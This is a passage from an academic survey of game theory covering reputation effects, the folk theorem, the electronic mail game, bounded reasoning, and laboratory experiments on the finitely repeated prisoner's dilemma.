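But the long-lived player may not keep her reputation. Wolitzky describes a 2004 theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, which assumes that any signal can follow any action and that the committed behaviour is not an equilibrium of a single round. Under these assumptions, if she is an ordinary player, her opponents eventually become almost certain that she isn't committed.

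The firm in Vong's example gets good results 90 per cent of the time from high quality and 50 per cent from low. If customers are 99.9 per cent sure that the firm is committed to high quality, and expect low quality from an uncommitted firm, a single bad result lowers their confidence only to 99.5 per cent. An uncommitted firm can therefore save money by providing low quality now and then. Its lapses may be rare, but they never stop, and in the long run they reveal that it is not committed to high quality.

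This doesn't contradict the payoff guarantee. A firm with a discount factor of 0.999 cares mainly about the first few thousand periods, and its reputation can last that long. The guarantee applies to the firm's payoff measured from the start, with its patience held fixed, while the theorem of Cripps and colleagues describes periods so distant that the firm hardly cares about them.

A little more doubt can make reputations last. If the firm's type may change in each period, for instance because it gets new managers, customers can never become permanently sure that it is an ordinary firm, and a version of the guarantee holds at every date. Reputations also recover if customers remember only the last few periods. Wolitzky describes a model in which a firm builds trust by behaving well for several periods, exploits that trust once its record is clean, and then starts again.

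In Vong's model, a tiny error in customers' beliefs about a committed firm's record can also destroy the guarantee, but only if no behaviour could produce the record they expect. Suppose the committed firm provides high quality only 80 per cent of the time, so that 82 per cent of its results are good, but customers expect 83 per cent. An ordinary firm can match the record customers expect by providing high quality 82.5 per cent of the time. Vong proves that it can then build a reputation for doing so, which means the guarantee survives.

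Pei (2020) found another limit. Suppose diners want to eat at a restaurant only if its cook is both talented and hard-working. By working hard every night, the cook can convince them that she will keep working hard, but not necessarily that she is talented. In general, a patient player in this position has no guarantee. Wolitzky explains that she has one if her opponents have only two actions and talented players gain more from hard work, because hard work is then also evidence of talent.

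Luo and Wolitzky (2025) consider a player who receives private information before each action. In Vong's summary, opponents who know how often she takes each action still don't know her strategy. For example, the public may know that a court convicts 60 per cent of defendants but not whether it convicts the guilty ones. A useful guarantee is harder to obtain in this setting too.

### Opponents who also look ahead

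Short-lived opponents respond to what they expect now. A long-lived opponent also considers how changing his behaviour would affect what happens later, and this weakens the guarantee even if he is much less patient than the player building the reputation.

Suppose Ann takes her Stackelberg action in every round while Bob responds badly. Bob will become convinced that she will continue as long as he behaves as he has so far, but he learns nothing about what she would do if he switched to the response she wants. He may suspect that she would punish him, and if so he is right not to switch, however long her record is. Wolitzky notes that noise can help. If the players see only imperfect public signs of each other's actions, and any sign can appear whatever they do, Bob will sometimes see how Ann responds to what looks like a switch. He eventually learns her whole strategy, and a sufficiently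 patient Ann gets her guarantee back.

When both players are equally patient, the guarantee can fail even if they want the same thing. In an example from Cripps and Thomas (1997), both players get 1 if both choose *B*, and 0 otherwise. Each has a small chance of being committed to *B*. If the players are patient and the doubts are small, there is an equilibrium in which both players' average payoffs are close to 0, even though one would expect each to choose *B* until the other joins in. A patient player can spend a long time persuading the other, but an equally patient opponent needs correspondingly more persuasion before he changes his behavior.

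Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee would not help in the prisoner's dilemma in any case. The best single action to commit to is defection, since a short-lived opponent would defect against a player committed to cooperating. The guaranteed payoff is therefore only the 0 that each player gets from mutual defection. Cooperation requires a type that responds to what the opponent does, such as tit-for-tat, and many other types respond in different ways.

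### Choosing the irrational type

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows how much the prediction depends on this choice. If a feasible pair of average payoffs gives both players more than a one-round equilibrium does, then the possible presence of some type of player, however unlikely, supports an equilibrium with approximately those payoffs if the game is long enough.

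For example, suppose Row and Column both cooperate in three rounds out of every four, and in the fourth Row defects while Column cooperates. With the usual payoffs, Row averages 1.125 and Column averages 0.5. To support this pattern, let each player have a 1 per cent chance of being a commitment type who follows the pattern until somebody breaks it and then defects for the rest of the game.

Column is the player more tempted to break the timetable. With *n* rounds left, doing so gives her at most 1.5 now and 0 afterwards. If she keeps to it and Row is the commitment type, she gets about 0.5*n*. If Row is standard, the worst that can happen is that he betrays her at once, which costs her 1. She therefore keeps to the timetable if

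$$0.01 \times 0.5n - 0.99 \times 1 > 1.5,$$

which is true when more than about 500 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the players therefore follow this lopsided timetable for 95 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent chance of a tit-for-tat player would have led them to cooperate equally.

Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem uses a more elaborate commitment type, which punishes a deviation for a limited time and then returns to the agreed path. With two players, this type can support any feasible payoffs above what each player could guarantee alone, including some below those of a one-round equilibrium. Patient players can reach the same payoffs in an endlessly repeated game even when they have no doubts about each other's rationality, a result called the folk theorem.

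Kreps and Wilson had written that if a clever choice of doubt can produce any result, the analysis comes down to choosing the doubt, and "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". Fudenberg and Maskin are less pessimistic. They suggest arguing for or against an equilibrium by how believable the irrational type behind it is. By that standard, tit-for-tat has an advantage over the lopsided timetable, because it is a simple rule that a real player might follow.

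Fudenberg and Maskin choose a type and show that one equilibrium has the desired payoffs, whereas Levine and Fudenberg allow almost any mixture of types that includes the right one and find a minimum payoff for the patient player that holds in every equilibrium. So predictions are most secure when a patient player faces a series of short-lived opponents, and least secure when two long-lived players face each other.

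### Large differences that are unlikely, and small ones that are certain

The tough monopolist is improbable, but its payoffs are very different from the usual ones. An ordinary monopolist loses 1 by fighting instead of accepting an entrant, while in Kreps and Wilson's model a tough one gains 1. In the opposite kind of doubt, nobody knows the monopolist's exact payoffs, but everybody knows they are within 0.2 of the original ones. Every possible monopolist then prefers accepting an entrant to fighting her. If *b* = 0.5 and the entrants' own payoffs vary no more than this, every entrant prefers unopposed entry to staying out. Selten's argument then still works from the last town back to the first, even with a million towns.

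Weinstein and Yildiz study repeated games in which the stage game, the single round being repeated, is dominance-solvable, meaning that each player has only one rationalizable action. They prove that for any such stage game there is a margin within which changes to the payoffs don't affect the prediction. If it is common knowledge that no payoff differs from the original by more than this margin, the only sequential equilibrium is to play the one-round solution in every round. The same margin works for a game of any length.

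To see why, suppose there is a last round in which somebody might depart from the one-round solution. A player's action in that round can't affect later rounds, so only the current payoff matters. Of the possible departures in that round, the one that repeated deletion would eliminate first was clearly worse than some alternative in the original game, and small changes in payoffs can't make up the difference. So no such round can exist. The theorem doesn't cover stage games with several rationalizable outcomes, such as the attack game, where small doubts about payoffs can determine what the players do.

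Their other theorem allows larger differences. They show that any collection of commitment types in any finitely repeated game can be replaced with rational players who are unsure of their own payoffs, just as they replaced the tit-for-tat player.

The construction gives this rational player two reasons to follow the commitment type's plan. Before the last round, he follows it because he expects some unusual opponents to reward him in the last round, and he can be sure of that reward only if he has followed the plan in every earlier round. In the last round, no later reward is possible, so he needs another reason. He believes that one of his own actions gives him a slightly higher payoff than the others and that the opponent's earlier moves reveal which one. By then, those moves have convinced him that it is the action the plan requires.

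A doubt about payoffs can change the prediction even when everybody is rational. In these games, it doesn't if everyone knows, and knows that everyone knows, and so on, that the payoffs are close to the original ones. Weinstein and Yildiz also point out that a researcher who only observes play could hardly tell whether the players were irrational commitment types or rational players with unusual beliefs.

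### Doubt about the number of rounds

Rational players who have no doubts about the payoffs can also cooperate if they are slightly unsure how long the game will last. Neyman proves this in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. His result also covers other games. For any feasible payoffs that give each player more than he could guarantee alone, a finitely repeated version of the game with a little doubt about its length has a Nash equilibrium with approximately those payoffs.

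The doubt is small in several ways. Both players always know the number of rounds to within one. With probability close to 1, they both know it exactly, each knows that the other knows it, and so on, for a number of levels equal to a small fraction of the number of rounds. The actual number of rounds also hardly ever differs much from the expected number.

Such a chain can be very long and still be too short for backward induction. If the fraction is 5 per cent and the game has 1,000 rounds, the players have about fifty levels of knowledge about its length, but working back from the last round to the first takes 999 levels. The payoffs and the players' rationality can be common knowledge throughout, so no player needs to imitate an irrational type.

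Like Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, this result adds possible outcomes without ruling out the old one. Two players who are unsure of the number of rounds may still defect in every round, because defecting is the best reply to an opponent who always defects, however long the game lasts.

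## What if the players themselves reason imperfectly?

Backward induction and the proof for the mail game both assume that players can follow any number of steps of reasoning and are sure of each other's reasoning. Rubinstein suspected that this assumption caused his paradox, since his proof uses mathematical induction and people don't reason that way. The structure theorem relies on the same assumption, since it changes only players' beliefs about payoffs.

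### Stopping after three steps

For simplicity, this example uses the military version of the mail game, in which a player who chooses *B* in state *a* loses L whatever the other does. Here M = 1, L = 1.1, and one message in a hundred is lost.

Suppose the players reason only a few steps. Their starting guess, step 0, is that the other player chooses *B* whatever the screen shows. A one-step player chooses the best reply to that guess, a two-step player the best reply to a one-step player, and so on.

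A one-step player chooses *A* only if the screen shows 0, because the state is then certainly or almost certainly *a*. If a two-step Ann sees 1, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Bob sees 0 and will play *A*, so she plays *A* as well. If she sees 2, she knows that Bob sees at least 1, so she plays *B*. The next steps work in the same way:

| Steps of reasoning | Ann plays *B* if she sees | Bob plays *B* if he sees |
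|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| 2 | 2 or more | 1 or more |
| 3 | 2 or more | 2 or more |
| 4 | 3 or more | 2 or more |
| 33 | 17 or more | 17 or more |
| 34 | 18 or more | 17 or more |

A player who stops at step 3 therefore plays *B* on seeing 17. Ann would need 34 steps of reasoning to play *A* at that number. Rubinstein's proof continues the same process indefinitely.

The table comes from a model in Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014). Each player can reason a certain number of steps and believes the other player can reason fewer. In the table, everybody thinks the other player is exactly one step behind. Players who reason more deeply then need more messages, and no number is enough for all of them.

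Strzalecki's main theorem is that the same number of messages is enough for all players to choose *B*, however deeply they reason, if deep reasoners give enough weight to opponents who reason much less deeply. Suppose a tenth of all players are zero-step players, and everyone else judges the proportions of shallower players correctly. If Ann sees 1, she believes there is at least a 10 per cent chance that Bob plays *B* regardless. The chance that he plays *A* is then at most 0.9 × 0.5025, or about 45 per cent, and her expected payoff from *B* is at least 0.05. So she plays *B* after one message even if she can reason a thousand steps.

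Such a small share is enough only because L is barely larger than M. When L = 2, players coordinate after one message only if about a third of them are zero-step players. If there are fewer, coordination begins after more messages.

Strzalecki also adds players who reason without limit and know how common such players are. With L = 2, everyone can still coordinate after enough messages if fewer than a third of the players reason without limit. Coordination depends on how deeply players expect others to reason, since a player who can reason further but has the same beliefs about others makes the same choice.

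Limited reasoning stops the argument against *B*, but players still need some reason to expect *B*, so the outcome also depends on what zero-step players are assumed to do. If they always choose *A*, so does everybody else. If they toss a coin, a one-step player gives *B* a 50 per cent chance, below the 52.4 per cent she needs to choose it, so everybody again plays *A*. But Strzalecki's results also hold if zero-step players choose *A* up to some high number of messages and *B* after that.

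### Losing count

Players' counting errors can also interrupt the argument. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, imagines a machine that can't display 18, so it shows 17 for two turns and then jumps to 19. Suppose Ann has this machine and both players know it.

When Ann's screen shows 17, her true count may be 17 or 18, and in each case Bob's reply may or may not have been sent. Bob's screen shows 16 in only one of these four cases, which has a probability of about 25 per cent. If he plays *B* from 17 onwards, *B* is worth about 0.47 to her, so she plays it. Bob can then safely play *B* when his screen shows 17, because Ann's must show 17 too. At lower numbers, Rubinstein's argument still applies, so both play *A*.

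If Ann's screen shows 40, the fault doesn't affect what she knows, but she can now play *B* because the chain of inferences that starts at 0 stops before reaching 40. The players coordinate on *B* in state *b* about 72 per cent of the time when one message in a hundred is lost, and 99.7 per cent when one in ten thousand is. Unlike in Rubinstein's game, their average payoff therefore approaches the payoff under common knowledge as the network improves.

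With these payoffs, Bob can play *B* at 17 if he thinks there is at least a 5.3 per cent chance that Ann will lose count and be unable to tell 17 from 18. Dulleck shows that if players become more likely to lose count as the numbers grow, there is an equilibrium in which they coordinate from some number onwards.

But not every kind of rough counting helps. If both players count in threes and their groups overlap by exactly half, each again faces roughly even odds about the other's group, and Rubinstein's result holds again. Dulleck's players coordinate because one player has a group of counts that overlaps unevenly with the other's.

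### Confidence that fades

Players who can reason without limit may still doubt that others do. Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020) study this doubt in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* by changing how players delete actions.

The first round of deletion is the usual one, and removes actions that are not a best reply to any belief. After that, players have only limited confidence that the others have followed the argument. A sequence of probabilities

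$$\lambda = (\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3, \ldots)$$

describes this confidence. In round *n* + 1, a player must give probability at least $\lambda_n$ to the other choosing an action that survived the first *n* rounds. With the remaining probability, she may expect anything at all. If every term is 1, the procedure gives the ordinary rationalizable actions. Three ones followed by zeros describe a player who relies on three orders of belief in rationality and assumes nothing beyond them.

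Their example is the earlier mail game in which θ is either −2/5 or 2/5. A player whose last message went unanswered thinks there is a two-thirds chance it was lost, and she holds back if she thinks the other player is more than 40 per cent likely to hold back.

Suppose she is 90 per cent confident of the other's reasoning at every order, and that her doubt does not depend on the number of messages. If a rational player one message behind her would hold back, she puts the chance that the other player holds back at 0.9 × 2/3, or 60 per cent, at least, so she holds back too. Since she is equally confident at every order, the argument can be repeated indefinitely. Germano and colleagues note that any constant confidence above two-thirds is enough. If she may suspect irrationality mainly in an opponent who is one message behind, she needs confidence of about 73 per cent.

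If her confidence falls by a tenth with each order, it is below 39 per cent by the ninth. She can then expect the other player to attack with a probability above 60 per cent, which makes attacking a best reply.

| Confidence at successive orders | What rational players may do in this mail game |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Never attack |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, … | Never attack |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, … | Attack or hold back from the fourth message onwards |
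| 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, … | Attack or hold back from the ninth message onwards, if not before |

Germano and colleagues prove both patterns for games in general. For any model with finitely many types, there is a threshold *p* below 1 such that the discontinuity of the structure theorem persists as long as no term of the sequence falls below *p*. If small changes in beliefs can make an action the only rationalizable one by a clear margin, they can still do so when players have these doubts. An analyst therefore still has the same problem choosing between strict equilibria.

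If the sequence falls towards zero, however slowly, the discontinuity disappears. Any action that is rationalizable by a clear margin remains possible for all types with similar enough beliefs. A sequence that settles at an intermediate value, such as 0.5, may fall under neither theorem.

Players' confidence in each other's rationality can begin to fall at any order of belief, even after a million orders of certainty. A doubt that starts so late is as remote as the doubt about payoffs that remains after a long exchange of messages, but it can make attacking possible again when the doubt about payoffs has made it impossible.

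Whether players attack depends on which arises at a higher order, their doubt about the payoffs or their doubt about each other's rationality. For any given number of messages, players hold back if they are confident enough of each other's rationality to a high enough order. But for any given sequence of confidence levels that fades to zero at higher orders, players can attack once they have exchanged enough messages. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006) model both kinds of knowledge explicitly in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*. They similarly find that rational players can coordinate on *B* only if their mutual knowledge of the payoffs extends to a higher order than their mutual knowledge of each other's rationality.

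### Doubt about how deeply others think

A player may be sure that others are rational but unsure how many levels of belief they have. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018), a player of depth 1 has beliefs about the payoffs but none about other people's beliefs, and acts as if the opponent might do anything. A player of depth 2 also has beliefs about the opponent's beliefs, and so on. Standard models assume that everyone has infinite depth and that this is common belief. Heifetz and Kets keep the infinite depth but let common belief in it fail at some high order.

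In one of their examples, two people decide whether to invest. The payoffs are those of the attack game, and θ is either 2 or −1. If a player thinks both values are equally likely, the expected value of θ is ½, so investing is best if she expects the other to invest, and staying out is best if she doesn't. If a player of depth 1 changes her estimate of θ slightly, both choices remain reasonable, and she has no higher-order beliefs that could rule one out.

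A player of depth 2 who faces such an opponent can therefore also choose either action. So can a player of depth 3 who faces a player of depth 2, and eventually a player of infinite depth who thinks her opponent's depth is finite. The argument then extends to players who only think that the other player thinks this, and so on to any order. Like the reasoning in the mail game, it spreads from type to type, but here it extends the freedom to choose either action instead of removing it.

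Heifetz and Kets apply this to Carlsson and van Damme's game, in which the players' signals contain small errors. When players have infinite depth of reasoning but common belief in that fails at some high order, both actions remain reasonable for nearly every signal between 0 and 1 if the errors are small enough, so the risk-dominant action is no longer the only prediction.

They also prove that in some models of this kind, every strict equilibrium is robust. Suppose all players of depth 1 invest. Investing is then strictly best for players of depth 2, and so on for each greater depth. If players of depth 1 don't invest, the same reasoning gives an equilibrium in which nobody invests. Both equilibria survive small changes in beliefs. An analyst can therefore choose the equilibrium that gives both players more, or the risk-dominant one, and the choice will survive small errors in the model,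 but she needs a reason other than robustness to choose between them.

This result holds only for suitably constructed models, and it depends on how one measures closeness. Heifetz and Kets treat a player who stops at depth 5 as clearly different from one who continues to depth 6, even if their first five levels of belief are identical. Unlike the commitment types of Kreps and colleagues, their shallow players don't follow a fixed plan. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result to cases in which someone only suspects that someone else suspects, and so on through a long chain, that somebody reasons to a finite depth.

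### Do the paradoxes refute common belief in rationality?

These models show what happens without common belief in rationality. Lederman argues that the coordinated attack and the mail game are reasons to reject the assumption itself. He sets out the attack puzzle as a conflict between three claims:

1. Rational generals attack only if they commonly believe that they will.
2. Messages that may get lost can't give them this common belief.
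3. It can be rational to attack after a few messages.

Lederman accepts the second and third claims and rejects the first. The proof of the first depends on common belief in rationality, which is missing in cases like that of his generals who once suspected each other of being fanatics. By "rational" he means only that an action makes sense. One might call people irrational for choosing *B* in an odd experiment, but Lederman thinks it is implausible to call them irrational in the many everyday situations where they act together after a few uncertain messages.

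He also argues that being rational doesn't require common belief in rationality. Decision theory requires a rational person to be certain of the laws of logic, but not of the laws of physics. Another person's rationality is, like a law of physics, a fact about the world that could have been false. He therefore regards the assumption as a useful simplification, like treating a moving object as a single point. Results that depend on this simplification may not hold for real people, so theorists shouldn't conclude from the mail game that people need common knowledge to coordinate.

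One reply is to stipulate that the generals have common belief in rationality, in which case they still can't attack. Lederman accepts this, but says that nobody has a strong intuition about such generals.

A more serious difficulty is that people might choose *B* even when they have common belief in rationality. Dulleck's players make the best choice given what they can distinguish, and each can be sure that the other does too, yet they coordinate because one of them sometimes loses count of the messages. So people sensibly playing *B* doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Lederman partly concedes this, since his official claim is only that some assumption about common knowledge must be false. He also argues that attacking still seems reasonable for a general who has followed every message exactly. That general might think that the other has received three messages, and that any sensible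 person would attack after three.

That answer relies on our sharing his intuition about the careful general. It also leaves open how much doubt about rationality the general needs. In the example of Germano and colleagues, players who are 90 per cent confident of rationality at every order never attack, even though they lack common belief in it. Giving up the assumption allows *B*, but to explain why people play it, we have to specify at which order they stop being confident and what they expect beyond that point.

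### Near-best play and simple machines

Limited reasoning can remove a jump in the prediction in the mail game but create one in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In both games, limited reasoning interrupts a long chain of inferences. In the mail game, both actions are possible when the payoffs are common knowledge, and the chain that eliminates *B* starts only when messages can get lost. Interrupting it therefore restores the common-knowledge prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chain starts from the last round and produces the common-knowledge prediction, so interrupting it leads away from that prediction.

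In the simplest example, the players in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma each reason a fixed number of steps from the guess that the other plays tit-for-tat. A one-step player cooperates through round 99 and defects in round 100, which earns her 1.5 in that round instead of 1. A two-step player expects this and defects from round 99, and a three-step player defects from round 98. Two three-step players therefore cooperate for 97 rounds, although common knowledge of rationality was supposed to rule out cooperation altogether.

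Radner's *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives* (1980) considers players who reason well but are content with nearly the best payoff. The paper is about competing firms, but the idea applies directly to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. Over a hundred rounds, each gets 100 points. Either player could get at most 100.5, by defecting only in the last round. If both are willing to give up that half point, or 0.005 per round, neither has a reason to change, and they cooperate throughout.

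The length of the game matters here, as it did for the tit-for-tat player. If players won't give up half a point in total and don't randomize, their plans can't include any cooperation, for the same reason as in a Nash equilibrium. But a fixed tolerance per round, however small, allows cooperation if the game is long enough. At 0.001 points per round, the game needs 500 rounds.

Players might also reconsider at each point and compare what they are giving up with the number of rounds left. With a tolerance of 0.01 per round, they can then cooperate until the last 49 rounds and defect from there, which means cooperating in 99.5 per cent of a 10,000-round game. However, constant defection also remains an equilibrium, unlike in the tit-for-tat model of Kreps and colleagues.

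Settling for a nearly best action is closely related to doubting others' rationality. Germano and colleagues prove that if players are confident enough of each other's rationality at every order, any action they might choose could also be chosen by fully confident players who tolerate a small loss. In their attack game, 96.6 per cent confidence at every order corresponds to tolerating a loss of at most 0.1.

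Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, limits the plans that players can carry out. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A plan to cooperate until the opponent defects, and to defect from then on, also needs two.

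Against an opponent with this second plan, the only profitable change is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100. A machine needs 100 states to do this, because it has to count the rounds. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state, and it then repeats the same cycle of moves while the opponent keeps cooperating, so it either defects too soon or doesn't defect at all. If each player's machine has between 2 and 99 states, cooperation in all 100 rounds is therefore an equilibrium, even when it is common knowledge that both players choose their machines perfectly rationally.

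With 100 states each, either player could defect in the last round, so this equilibrium disappears. But Neyman shows that if the game is long enough, players can still do nearly as well as if they cooperated throughout, even when the number of states is the square or cube of the number of rounds. In his equilibria, each player begins with a complicated sequence of moves that the other's machine has to follow. Following it takes up so many of the machine's states that too few are left to count down to the end.

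## What do people do in these games?

In experiments, people cooperate in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, pass in the centipede game and repay loans that they could keep. Several theories predict this behaviour, so observing it doesn't show which of them is right. A player who cooperates may be selfish and imitating a commitment type, may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting someone, or may not look far enough ahead to see where backward induction leads. The most useful experiments are those where these explanations predict different behaviour. In a last round, for example, a selfish player has no reputation left to protect, and even a short-sighted one can see that defecting earns more, so cooperation there suggests a preference for it.

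Payoffs differ across experiments, so the figures below are converted to the earlier scale, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0.

### Changing the chance of meeting tit-for-tat

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues by controlling how much reason players had to doubt that their opponent was rational. Every player made 200 choices. In one treatment, they played twenty ten-round games against other people. In two others, the opponent had a chance of being a computer playing tit-for-tat, 50 per cent in one and 0.1 per cent in the other. In the last treatment, players changed partners after every round, so they could not build a reputation.

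People cooperated most when there was a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer, and least when they kept changing partners. By the end of each of the three treatments with ten-round games, over 60 per cent cooperated in round 1, more than half still did so for at least six rounds, and under 10 per cent did so in round 10. This is roughly what the reputation model predicts.

A doubt as small as the 0.1 per cent chance can overturn the standard prediction in theory, but in the experiment that chance made no statistically significant difference compared with having no computer. This is probably because people already suspected that some human opponents would return cooperation, and an extra 0.1 per cent chance added almost nothing to that suspicion.

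Some people who changed partners every round kept cooperating through all 200 rounds, though the cooperation rate was below 30 per cent in the last ten. Andreoni and Miller call this tendency "homemade altruism", and find that people's beliefs about how common altruists are may match the actual frequency. The experiment therefore supports the idea that players imitate cooperators, but it also indicates that real cooperators exist in some numbers. This makes the discontinuity hard to test in a laboratory, because the theory compares no doubt with a tiny doubt and people arrive with a fairly large one.

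### What people do when no later round is left

In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared twenty single-round games, each against a new opponent, with two ten-round games. In the second ten-round game, 67 per cent of players cooperated in round 1 and 27 per cent in round 10. A selfish player who was only imitating a cooperator would have defected in round 10. Cooper and colleagues estimate that 12 to 13 per cent of their subjects were altruists, which explains the cooperation in the single-round games but not the amount of cooperation in the ten-round games. Cooperation in the ten-round games also fell more slowly than the reputation model predicts, and they conclude that neither altruism nor reputation-building is enough by itself to explain the results.

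People cooperate more in repeated games than in single rounds, but this is weaker evidence for reputation building than it seems. Cooper and colleagues point out that repetition can also encourage people with a mild taste for cooperation to act on it. Such a person might defect in a single round because the other player probably won't cooperate. In a ten-round game, she may risk cooperating once, because if she finds a willing partner, they can cooperate for nine more rounds.

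A game with only two rounds makes it easier to see what people are doing. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students each play twenty such games, never against the same opponent twice. In each round, a player either took some points for herself or gave the other player three times as many. The total at stake over the two rounds was fixed, but the share in round 2 varied.

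| Share of the stakes in round 2 | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 30% | 16% | 22% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 70% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |

When everything was at stake in round 1, only 13 per cent of people cooperated in that round. More people cooperated in round 1 when there was more to gain in round 2, so they were looking at least one round ahead. Much of this early cooperation was an investment. When both rounds mattered and both players had cooperated in round 1, both cooperated again in only 11 per cent of games, and both defected in 55 per cent.

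Still, across the games where both rounds mattered, 20 per cent of choices in round 2 were cooperative, and a purely selfish player would never cooperate there. Andreoni and Samuelson explain both facts with a model in which people differ in how likely the other player must be to cooperate before they prefer to cooperate too. Neither player knows the other's requirement, so a player can cooperate in round 1 to appear willing to cooperate. Their model resembles the second model of Kreps and colleagues, in which each player may enjoy mutual cooperation.

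The model doesn't predict the first two rows of the table, where people cooperated more in round 2 than in round 1. Perhaps they were being generous when it cost them little.

### Does cooperation unravel with experience?

If players learn that opponents usually defect in round 10, they should start defecting in round 9, then in round 8, and so on. Two early experiments gave opposite results. In Selten and Stoecker's experiment (1986), people played 25 ten-round games, and the average round in which they intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. In Andreoni and Miller's treatment without computers, the average first defection came later with experience, moving from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

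Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) resolved the conflict in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with over 200 students, most of whom played thirty games. They found that beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most people settle on a threshold strategy: they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. In the earlier experiments, 52 per cent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 79 per cent in the last.

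As people learn this strategy, they make many fewer haphazard early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But once they have learned it, they slowly shift to defecting in earlier rounds. An average over all players combines the two effects, so it can move in either direction, depending on which is larger.

The new experiment also asked why people cooperate more in longer games. One popular answer is that they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues suggest that cooperation is simply a better bet when more rounds remain. Suppose a player considers only two plans, always defecting, or cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Let *H* be the number of rounds, 1 + *g* the payoff to a lone defector and −ℓ the payoff to a lone cooperator. If the other player follows the cooperative plan with probability *q*, that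 plan is worth *qH* − (1 − *q*)ℓ to her, and always defecting is worth *q*(1 + *g*). Cooperating is the better of the two if

$$q > \frac{\ell}{(H-1)+\ell-g}.$$

With the payoffs used in earlier sections and a hundred rounds, the right-hand side is about 1 per cent. The experiment used shorter games and less favourable payoffs:

| Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator loses | Rounds | Confidence needed | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
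|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The games in the two middle rows require the same confidence, but one is twice as long. If people cooperated because they could not follow long chains of reasoning, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. Yet cooperation rates in round 1 did not differ significantly, even in the later games. This counts against limited foresight as the reason longer games start more cooperatively, though people may still reason only a few steps when they choose when to defect.

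All four versions showed signs of slow unravelling. In the most cooperative version, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier every ten games, and nearly 90 per cent of players still cooperated in round 1 by the end. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person and simulated a thousand games. In the simulations of the most cooperative version, round 1 cooperation kept falling but could stay above 80 per cent long after the experiment would have ended. In the other three versions, it soon dropped below 10 per cent. Removing the most cooperative people from the simulation sped up unravelling, but apparently only slightly.

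### Twenty days of play

A simulation based on thirty games may poorly predict how people play their four-hundredth. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) brought the same people back online for twenty weekdays. Each day, participants played twenty ten-round games with changing, anonymous partners. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, playing about 375 games each.

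On the first day, over 80 per cent of players cooperated in round 1. Over about the first week, players began defecting earlier in the game, as in the shorter experiments. From day 7 onwards, Mao and colleagues found no significant day-to-day change in when people first defected.

The players divided into two groups. Of the 94, 58 began defecting in earlier and earlier rounds, typically somewhere from round 10 to round 7. The other 36 almost never defected first, and from the second day on they earned less than the first group every day. They were probably not selfish imitators, who would have defected in round 10, or people who hadn't noticed that defecting paid, since they had hundreds of chances to notice. In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did.

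A minority of this size can stop the unravelling even if everyone else is selfish. Suppose 40 per cent of players never defect first and everybody else starts defecting in round 7. A selfish player who gets in before them, in round 6, earns 2 from that point on. If she waits until round 10 instead, she earns 1 in round 6. She then has a 60 per cent chance of losing 1 in round 7 and a 40 per cent chance of having met a steady cooperator, who is worth 1 in each of rounds 7, 8 and 9 and 2 in round 10. Waiting is worth

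$$1 - 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2.4,$$

so she shouldn't defect in round 6. If only 20 per cent were steady cooperators, waiting would be worth 1.2 and the unravelling would continue.

Kreps and colleagues used the same reasoning, but they needed only a tiny doubt because their game could be very long. A ten-round game requires a large doubt, which these players had.

Embrey and colleagues expected cooperators to make less difference. Mao and colleagues watched people for much longer, so their result is better evidence about the long run, at least for games that favour cooperation. But their set-up may have encouraged cooperation, because the players knew how long the experiment would last and could guess that they would meet the same people again, though without recognizing them. Nobody has shown that 40 per cent is a typical share of steady cooperators elsewhere.

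### Loans and homemade doubts

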